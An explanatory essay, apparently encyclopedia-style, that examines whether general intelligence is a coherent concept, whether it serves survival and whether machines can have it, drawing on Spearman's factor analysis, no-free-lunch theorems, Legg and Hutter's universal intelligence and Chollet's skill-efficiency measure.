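# Whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, and whether intelligence is a tool for survival

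## The three claims and what would count for or against them

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. General intelligence means an ability that helps with many kinds of task. Psychologists study intelligence through mental tests, biologists compare it across species, and several companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Specialists disagree about how to define intelligence. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* quotes the editors of a standard handbook as writing that "there has never been much agreement on what intelligence is". But according to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, most experts since the mid-1990s have accepted one description of it, as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and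 learning quickly from experience.

Some writers think the trouble goes deeper than wording, and their arguments tend to contain three claims:

- The disunity claim: general intelligence is not one measurable property.
- The survival view: intelligence is a tool by which an individual or a group survives and gains resources in a particular environment.
- The machine claim: what computers do when they process information is not intelligence in that sense.

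Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes all three claims. He doubts that the concept of intelligence is coherent, equates intelligence in biology with the ability to survive, and argues that a tool has only the intelligence of whoever designs or uses it. Although the claims fit together in his essay, evidence for one mostly doesn't support the others.

The survival view draws on two ideas from evolutionary biology. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because the individuals that carry them leave more offspring. Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes. Staying alive usually helps with that, but an organism can also reproduce successfully and then die. Female octopuses die once their young hatch, as Hoffmann (2022) mentions in *Intelligence in Light of Perspectivalism*, and their species persist. Fitness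 also doesn't guarantee that a species will last, since a trait can spread because it helps individuals breed and still be useless or harmful when conditions change. So a writer who calls intelligence a tool for survival might mean that it keeps individuals alive, helps their group, raises fitness or makes species last. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that general intelligence has given humans enormous practical power but doubts that it helps a species to endure.

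### Holding one claim without the others

One can accept the disunity claim without accepting the other two. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to this position in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity, and they describe it in terms of goals of any kind, without giving survival a special place. But they still ascribe intelligence to AI systems, which they expect to combine superhuman ability in some areas with odd failures in others. Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020) also rejects general intelligence, and it treats the line between human "thinking" and machine "computing" as an accident of vocabulary, much as we say that people swim but not that submarines do.

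The survival view is part of what Klotz calls the "standard narrative", which he criticises. In this narrative, general intelligence is the most powerful adaptation that evolution has produced, and AGI is the next step. Someone who accepts this narrative believes that intelligence arose as a tool for survival, that it is one thing, and that machines can have it too.

The machine claim does not depend on the survival view either. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that current neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical connections) lack the structure that genuine understanding requires, however large they are. Because this argument is about architecture, a reader could accept it and still believe that human intelligence is a single measurable capacity with no essential connection to survival.

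Mixed positions are also possible. Hoffmann thinks that intelligence takes many forms and that its core is adaptation to an environment, but still accepts that machine learning systems have some intelligence.

The machine claim does follow, however, if the survival view defines intelligence as the ability to keep oneself going and if machines have no survival of their own to secure. Deery makes roughly this argument in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, saying that survival needs shape a natural species' intelligence and are the proper measure of it, and that engineers cannot supply an equivalent for artificial systems. The argument depends heavily on the premise about machines. Bruiger allows that an AI which was itself an artificial organism would have its own intelligence, so even on his definition the machine claim depends on what people build.

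A second inference, from the survival view to the disunity claim, looks weaker. indi.ca's *The Myth Of General Intelligence* notes that a cheetah is fast on open ground and slow under water, and argues that there can be no general intelligence because there is no general environment. But an animal whose surroundings keep changing might do best with an ability that transfers between settings. Bruiger himself says that stable conditions favour automatic, specialised behaviour, and that any pressure towards general ability would come from unstable ones. Evidence is needed to determine whether selection did produce such an ability.

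### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

One meaning comes from mental testing, and it requires the idea of a correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together across a group. To compute it for two tests, take each person's distance from the group average on each test, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), multiply the two distances, and average the products over everyone:

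r = (1/n) Σ z₁z₂

Here n is the number of people, and z₁ and z₂ are one person's two distances. People who are well above average on both tests, or well below on both, raise r, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. Small values can still matter. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) puts the correlation between childhood test scores and later mortality at about 0.15 to 0.2 in size, with higher scorers less likely to die. In such studies, an advantage of 15 IQ-type points typically goes with a 20–25% lower risk. We can't tell from the correlation whether test ability protects people or whether something else, such as a comfortable home, raises scores and lengthens lives.

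In a school class, the pupil with the widest vocabulary is more likely than most to be quick at arithmetic and good at picture puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904. Psychometric g is the single statistical factor that summarises it. Causal g is the separate idea that one real capacity in the mind or brain produces it.

Another meaning is breadth, the range of different tasks that a person, animal or machine can do or learn to do. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of one person who can cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a movie. Breadth comes in degrees. The encyclopedia-style entry *General intelligence* notes that humans can work out how to launch space probes but cannot reverse a strong cryptographic scrambling function, and warns against concluding from such failures that humans are no more general than chimpanzees.

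General intelligence could also mean success in any environment. A party guest with this ability could work out how to win any unfamiliar board game without a rulebook, however many games there were. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalised a similar idea as universal intelligence, a measure that averages an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. People fall far short of the maximum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that almost all human plans would quickly fail if people were moved to the deep sea or the centre of a star.

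These meanings differ more than their shared name suggests. Psychometric g concerns differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and hence no g, but everyone could still cook, read and argue. Conversely, a collection of programs that only do arithmetic might show a strong common factor across arithmetic tests, though none of them would have much breadth.

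One public argument has already become confused because people didn't keep these meanings apart. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this line of argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They answer that humans have neither. They also look forward to machines that outperform people, so their denial that human intelligence is general doesn't support the machine claim.

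### Four charges behind the word "fallacy"

Critics sometimes call general intelligence a fallacy, though strictly a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, not a concept. They may be making any of four charges, each of which needs its own support: that the term is ill defined, that it names several things, that what it names cannot be placed on one scale, or that its users treat a statistical summary as a thing (reification).

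To show that a term is ill defined, a critic would need cases where careful people apply the same definition to the same facts and reach different verdicts. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement of exactness to criticize a dictionary definition that relies on "understand" and "learn well", words that are about as unclear as "intelligence" itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "human-level intelligence", since it is unclear which human should be the standard. These objections seem to have real force against loose talk of AGI.

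It has little force against psychometric g, which researchers compute by a stated procedure, or against universal intelligence, which has a formula. Disagreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can disagree about which definition is best even when every candidate is clear. A vague word can also be worth making more precise. Chen retells Carnap's example of "fish", which once included whales and seals until zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept.

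The charge that "general intelligence" names several things can be about the word or about the abilities it refers to. The charge about the word is correct, since the term has at least the three meanings above. Carnap found a similar problem with "probability", which covered both the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and he found that much of the dispute about it came from mixing up the two. The charge about abilities is that even one meaning of "general intelligence" may cover separate capacities. Evidence that abilities vary independently would support this charge, for example if test scores did not correlate, an injury destroyed one skill and spared another, or training in one skill did not improve others. indi.ca points to the Olympics, where no one person wins all the speed events. This is some evidence, but not enough, since good sprinters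 might still be better than average at most other events.

Whether a single scale is possible depends on what is being compared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every type of task, gives each a weight and adds up a system's results. Another list with other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different answer. Suppose one system scores 9 for language and 3 for navigation, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the first system leads by 6 to 5.5. If navigation counts for 70%, the second leads by 5.7 to 4.8. Reversals like this under equally defensible weights would support the charge. They cannot occur if one system is better at everything, and they become rarer when abilities correlate strongly. Deary and colleagues report that the g factors from two different, varied sets of tests correlate highly, so the choice of tests changes the ranking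 of people only a little. Their result doesn't show that the same holds when comparing a person with a chess program.

The charge of reification is most closely associated with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man* accused psychologists of turning a vague concept into a "thing" with a place in the brain. The psychologist John B. Carroll replied in a retrospective review, *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (Carroll, 1995). He agreed that factors are not physical objects but denied that researchers who use them have to think they are. He described a factor as a dimension that helps explain observations, as mass and distance do in physics, and said that whether it causes anything is a hypothesis to test later.

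Carroll's reply works for psychometric g but leaves causal g open. The dispute there is over whether g explains test performance or test performance explains g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts a "reflective" variable, a real attribute that causes people's test performance, with a "formative" one, which is a consequence of that performance. A consumer price index is formative because it rises when bread and rent cost more but doesn't cause those increases. If g is like the index, saying that someone does well on tests because of high g explains nothing. Bruiger compares such explanations to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works by its "dormitive principle".

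The reification charge would gain support if a model without a general cause fitted the test data at least as well as a model with one, and if searches for a single underlying mechanism kept failing. It would lose support if researchers found that changing one property of the brain changed scores on all the tests together. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) explains that if one rival account, the mutualism model, is accurate, g is an index with no causal role, and searching for it in the brain or the genes is useless. Deary and colleagues regard g as a thoroughly replicated statistical finding but say its cause is still unknown.

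### Which evidence bears on which claim

Some of these questions can be investigated by measurement, and others depend on what a word should mean. The claim about machines mixes the two kinds most. Tests can establish what a system does, but whether that counts as intelligence depends partly on whether intelligence requires a system to have goals of its own, the way an organism has an interest in staying alive.

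| Kind of evidence | Disunity claim | Survival view | Machine claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Whether any learner could succeed in every environment | No direct bearing | Little, since the same limits apply to brains and machines |
| Test scores in people | Whether human abilities vary together, though not why | Relevant only alongside data on survival or offspring | No direct bearing |
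| Studies of individual animals and people | Whether one ability can fail while others remain | Whether abler individuals live longer or leave more offspring | Little |
| Comparisons between species | Whether abilities rise together from species to species | Whether ability goes with particular ways of life, or with species that last | Little |
| Philosophical argument | Which meaning is at issue | Whether the reason a trait evolved settles what it is | Whether intelligence requires own goals |
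| Tests of AI systems | Whether abilities that go together in people come apart in machines | Whether similar performance can occur without a need to survive | What machines can do, but not whether it counts as intelligence |

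## What mathematics says about intelligence that works everywhere

In December 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said on a podcast that it does not. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the objection mentioned earlier.

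LeCun's main example was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People play it badly compared with computers because searching through huge numbers of possible continuations helps a player win, and human memory cannot hold them. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But by generality he meant what a system could learn in principle, and he cited the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right program and unlimited time and memory. He said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

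### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed his side of the argument two months later. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival in the physical world required, such as walking and seeing. These things feel easy to us, although engineers find them hard to build into machines. Chess, which our ancestors didn't need, is hard for us and easy for computers. They reject the idea that humans are general because we can train for almost any task. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, has trained about as far as a human can, and computer programs still beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that people cannot adapt to a high level at many tasks outside the range evolution prepared them for.

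The chess example seems to show less than this, because it compares people and machines on only one task, which has little bearing on breadth. A family doctor may be worse than every specialist in that specialist's field and still treat more kinds of illness than any of them. Better evidence that humans lack breadth would be many tasks at which people make no progress even with practice.

They argue, against Hassabis, that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A counting argument supports this. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every setting of 60 on-off switches must cover 2^60 settings, about a billion billion. Each setting can receive either answer, so there are 2^(2^60) such rules. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, so it can represent at most 2^B different rules.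 Even a million billion bits could represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the 2^(2^60) rules. But almost all of these rules are long tables of unrelated answers, and it is not obvious that failing to learn one makes anyone less general.

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to drop AGI as a goal. They say a good goal must be feasible and internally consistent, and researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to do best, and think it very unlikely that one system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will beat a specialised system at either task.

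Their proposal still requires great breadth. It avoids the infeasible demand for success at everything by leaving out useless tasks, though they do not define usefulness. An advocate of AGI can restrict the goal in the same way. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. They object that this isn't truly general, but that is mostly an objection to the word. Measuring speed still requires choosing and weighting tasks.

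### No free lunch

Much of their case rests on a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simpler version that needs only counting.

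There are k^n rules that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs. A learner who has seen the correct output for m inputs can cross out every rule that disagrees, which leaves k^(n−m). For any input the learner hasn't seen, each of the k possible outputs comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of the remaining rules, so the observations don't favour any output over another.

In their example the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. Of these, 19^15, about 15 quintillion, send 0 to 0, and the same number send it to each of the other 18 numbers. Someone who counts all rules as equally likely must therefore give the answer "0" a chance of 1 in 19, the same as before any observations.

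One rival to the obvious rule adds (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) to the input x and wraps the result around a 19-hour clock. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule fits everything the learner has seen. At 0 the product is −352, so the rule outputs 9.

The rival rule looks contrived, but it can't be rejected for coming from a larger family of rules. Learning theory recommends choosing from a small family, because a large one can fit almost any data and then fail on new cases. The obvious rule belongs to a family of 361 straight-line rules, and the rival belongs to a different family of 361, which we get by fixing its cubic and square terms and letting the rest vary. Preferring straight lines is an assumption that the learner brings to the data, called an inductive bias. A learner whose bias helps it do better than chance on some rules does worse than chance on others, and over all rules the gains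 and losses cancel.

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each shrinks to zero. This is a separate argument, and it works only if the tasks have nothing in common. A person who learns to read once can use that skill in law, cooking and chess. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure and can harm it when they compete. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given set of tasks, so that has to be tested by experiment.

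### Why experience and evolution do not escape

A natural reply is that we learn from experience which assumptions to make. Simple rules have worked before, so a learner could learn to prefer them.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to learning from one problem to the next. Suppose a learner meets a series of problems and sees the whole correct rule after each one. Each problem has 19^19 possible rules. However many problems the learner has seen, each rule comes next in an equal share of the series that are still possible. Even if the rule was "the output equals the input" for a hundred problems in a row, that rule is no more likely for the next problem, unless the learner already assumed that later problems would resemble earlier ones.

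Evolution doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, even though natural selection makes no assumptions and just removes what fails. Their toy model has an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule. Every day the environment presents one of 19 numbers, and only creatures whose rule returns that number survive. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors got those three right. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, only 1 in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection has removed the failures without making the rest any better at handling something new.

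Real evolution did better than this. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that it started from a lopsided mixture, because molecules fall into some arrangements more readily than others, and that arrangements that compute simple functions would have been common early on. If they are right, natural selection can preserve and improve an ability to generalise, but "it helped our ancestors survive" does not fully explain why a brain copes with new situations. The explanation must also include the mixture that selection started with and the regularity of the world in which it worked.

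### A formula for universal intelligence

If counting all problems equally makes learning impossible, a measure of all-round intelligence has to count some problems more than others. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and identified their shared idea as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.

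To make this exact, they model the agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

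Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
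- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

For instance, an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Earning 0.9 in the simpler environment adds as much to an agent's score as earning 0.9 in each of 1,024 different environments of the more complex kind.

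Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and any fixed positive weight would make the total infinite. They justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests reward people for following this principle. When a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

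Survival has no special place in this measure. An environment might reward an agent for staying alive or for winning at noughts and crosses, and the environment's weight depends only on its complexity. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player can die by giving the sensible answer. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and hands over the note if the player says yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, since intelligence concerns the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. A defender of the survival view could accept the example and say that intelligence promotes survival on average, which a single unlucky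 case does not refute.

### What a preference for short programs achieves

The same weighting gives a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It combines the predictions of every possible program, giving more weight to shorter programs.

A standard way to score a forecast is to give it a penalty of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. Over a whole sequence of events, the penalties add up to log₂(1/P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. If one program in the mixture has weight w and gives the sequence probability P, the mixture must give it a probability of at least w × P, because that program's share contributes this much. So the mixture's total penalty is at most log₂(1/w) more than the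 program's. If w is 2^(−20), the mixture's total penalty is at most 20 bits higher, even over a million predictions.

In the 19-value example, "the output equals the input" has a very short program, but most rules do not. Writing out an arbitrary rule as a table takes about 81 bits, and there are fewer than 2^60 programs shorter than 60 bits, so fewer than one rule in a million has a program that short. A learner who prefers short programs soon settles on the obvious rule, and does badly if the true rule is one of the many with no pattern.

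This answers the no-free-lunch theorem by rejecting its equal weighting, but it doesn't show that the world is simple. Intelligence tests do reward the use of Occam's razor, which shows what people regard as intelligent, not what is likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

### The missing standard computer

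Another difficulty is that nobody can calculate K exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method exists for determining whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition and say that K can only be approximated. Any practical test based on the formula would therefore also be approximate.

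The choice of reference computer causes a deeper problem. A description that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Legg and Hutter thought this mattered little, because a fixed program can translate between the two languages, so switching changes K, the length of the shortest description, by at most a fixed amount. This is a reasonable defence for pure prediction, where the penalty for a bad choice has a limit that does not grow as data accumulate.

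*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the defence fails for agents that act. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights all computable environments in this way and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence when scored using its own reference computer. But the paper constructs a reference computer on which one particular environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally while the agent sticks to some fixed habit, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. An AIXI built on that computer keeps to the habit for as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing so, and therefore never gets evidence that the danger was unreal. If the habit is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary reference computer.

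Changing the scoring, without changing AIXI, can also make AIXI score badly. Suppose that AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever in some environment where every other first move leads to full reward. If this environment receives 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. For any behaviour that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference computer under which that behaviour scores very close to the maximum.

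Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped devise, is "entirely subjective". Their proofs use bizarre reference computers, which they say researchers should regard as unnatural, but there is no agreed account of what makes a reference computer natural. Requiring a short translation to and from an ordinary computer doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide which computers are ordinary. The proofs undermine the hope that mathematics alone supplies one correct scale, though they don't show that the computers people would actually choose give wildly different rankings. They therefore give some support to the disunity claim if general intelligence means success in any environment.

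Ebtekar and colleagues, again including Hutter, now accept that simplicity is relative, so they ask how short a description is for a learner that already has certain information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows the play by heart or knows where to find a copy. They prove that, whatever information a learner starts with, another forecaster can do substantially better only if its program contains extra information about the data. This is a strong result about prediction, but it doesn't obviously help with Leike and Hutter's problem, which arises when an agent has to choose between using what it knows and exploring.

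### Efficiency within a stated scope

Legg and Hutter's formula would also count an agent as extremely intelligent if all it did was look up its actions in the right table. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition because strong ability in every computable environment is beyond finite resources. But Leike and Hutter prove that an agent that a computer could run can get as close as one likes to the top score, at least when distant rewards count for less and less. The agent stores a table of what AIXI would do in every situation up to some fixed number of steps. The table would be impossibly large, and nobody could calculate its entries.

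*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has built in at the start, and generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the tasks go beyond what the system has met before. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, a designer can produce high skill at almost any task with little or no ability to go beyond it. The giant lookup table shows almost no intelligence by this definition, because somebody put all of its skill there beforehand.

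*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. If two people with the same background take up a card game, and one plays well after ten hours while the other needs fifty, the first is five times as efficient at learning the game on this measure. A full comparison would combine many such tasks. The same paper points out that generality comes in degrees on this definition too.

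Chollet's definition requires someone to choose the scope of tasks. He thinks that tests of general AI should use human intelligence as the benchmark and rely on knowledge similar to what humans start with. The ARC-AGI puzzles, on which AI companies now compare their models, grew out of this proposal. Using a human scope makes the measure usable, but a different scope could produce a different ranking. A bat would probably outrank a person if the tasks depended on hearing echoes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who now learns slowly but makes excellent decisions would be hard to judge by learning efficiency alone.

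Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's. They disagree with him about using humans as the benchmark, and they think he contradicts himself when he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". But people often use "general" with limits. A general store does not stock everything, but calling it general distinguishes it from a shoe shop.

### From "not universal" to "not general"

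No learner does better than others over all possible problems, so humans do well on only a tiny fraction of them. The argument against general intelligence is that human intelligence must therefore be specialised, but this doesn't follow, because that tiny fraction may include nearly all the problems that anyone ever meets.

For example, suppose that every problem in some world follows a 19-value rule that is a straight line on the 19-hour clock, and that a learner assumes this. Two observations determine the line, so the learner gets all 17 remaining inputs right, whichever of the 361 lines is the true one. Averaged over all 19^19 possible rules, the same learner does no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. The 361 lines make up less than a billionth of a billionth of those rules, yet they cover every problem in the learner's world. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a learner's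 breadth in a particular world from the share of all possible problems it can handle.

Our world is far from a random draw out of all possible worlds. Objects keep their shapes, causes tend to come before and near their effects, and a skill like counting works on sheep as well as on coins. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that many kinds of real-world data share simple structure, and that this is why a single type of model can learn across many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they reply that any argument from past success depends on the future being like the past, which, by the no-free-lunch result, nobody can derive from data alone. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can prove in advance. But it applies equally to expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, so it is hardly a special reason to doubt that people have broad abilities.

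Universality can be a handicap in a particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth will do better here than Hutter's universal agent, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by the universal agent. Google's self-driving system, however, would do worse than the universal agent in environments unrelated to driving. Human abilities presumably fall between the two, with assumptions that suit the Earth but still apply to many of the tasks found there.

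The mathematics doesn't vindicate Hassabis either, because his claim that the right kind of system can learn anything computable is too strong if learning means working out a pattern from data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learner that a computer could run, there is a computable sequence of zeros and ones that it gets wrong at every step. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of the one the learner rates as likelier at that point. A program can produce this sequence by running the learner, so the sequence is computable, but no amount of extra time, memory or data will help the learner predict it.

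Hassabis may have meant the weaker claim that a brain with enough paper and patience could carry out any program it was given. This is true, but a laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and following instructions is not the same as learning. His stronger point was that brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers could produce chess and aircraft, which suggests that their biases were not narrowly tied to hunting and gathering. A large collection of separate abilities that happened to cover the new tasks could also explain this, and no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with both that explanation and a single flexible ability.

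## Test scores in people and the general factor

If human abilities were separate, we might expect a person's skill at one task to predict little about their skill at an unrelated one. Spearman tested this on schoolchildren and published the results in 1904 in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

One of his groups came from a preparatory school with 33 boys. Spearman used their places in Classics, French, mathematics and "English", which meant all the lessons taught in English, such as history and scripture. He measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and the school gave him a ranking for musical talent. Boys who took music lessons could hear differences about half as large as those the other boys could hear, so he left the 11 boys without lessons out of his main comparisons. The correlations were:

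| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen of Spearman's correlations are positive. Boys who were good at Classics tended to be good at French, as one would expect, but also at telling two nearly identical notes apart. There were exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from outstanding intellectually.

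Older boys ranked higher in school but were no better than younger ones at telling pitches apart, which hid part of the correlation between school rank and pitch discrimination. When Spearman removed the effect of age, his estimate of that correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.69.

Measurement errors also hide correlations between abilities, because a boy who has a bad day on one test gets a rank that doesn't reflect his ability. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation between two abilities by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ is the correlation between repeated measurements of the first ability and r₂ is the same for the second. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target, so the true correlation between the positions they aimed at was 1. The man's sets of hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, the man's with each other at 0.74 and the woman's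 with each other at 0.36. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), which is almost exactly 1.

Spearman had already used the formula on children at a village school, where the corrected correlation between intelligence and fineness of the senses came out at 1.01, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. A second formula gave about 1.04 when he combined all three rankings for intelligence and all three for the senses, and 0.96 when he combined them two at a time. The average was almost exactly 1, and he concluded that what the different kinds of intelligence have in common is the same as what the senses have in common. This was a bold conclusion to draw from so few children, since with 22 boys, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

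The positive correlations themselves, known as the positive manifold, have held up much better. Holden and Tanenbaum note in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) that researchers have found them many times in different cultures and populations.

Spearman attributed the correlations between test scores to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This wording doesn't commit him to one real capacity, since a group of functions need not be one. He deliberately left the nature of the function for later work.

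### From correlations to a factor

To see how a factor comes out of a table of correlations, suppose that each person's score on a test has two parts:

zᵢ = aᵢ g + sᵢ

Here zᵢ is the score on test i, in standard deviations from the average, and g is the person's standing on a factor common to all the tests. The remainder, sᵢ, is specific to that test and includes luck. The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other. The test's loading, aᵢ, is its correlation with g. Since g is all that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

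Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, picture puzzles 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. The six correlations are then:

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Arithmetic and memory | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
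| Puzzles and memory | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. To find vocabulary's loading, the researcher multiplies its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divides by the correlation between those two: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel, which leaves the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loading is also the share of the variance in vocabulary scores (the square of their standard deviation) that is associated with the factor. The shares for the four tests are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 43.5%.

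There is a way to check whether a single factor fits. Divide the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations. Because each product contains all four loadings once, the answer should be the same however we choose the pairs:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

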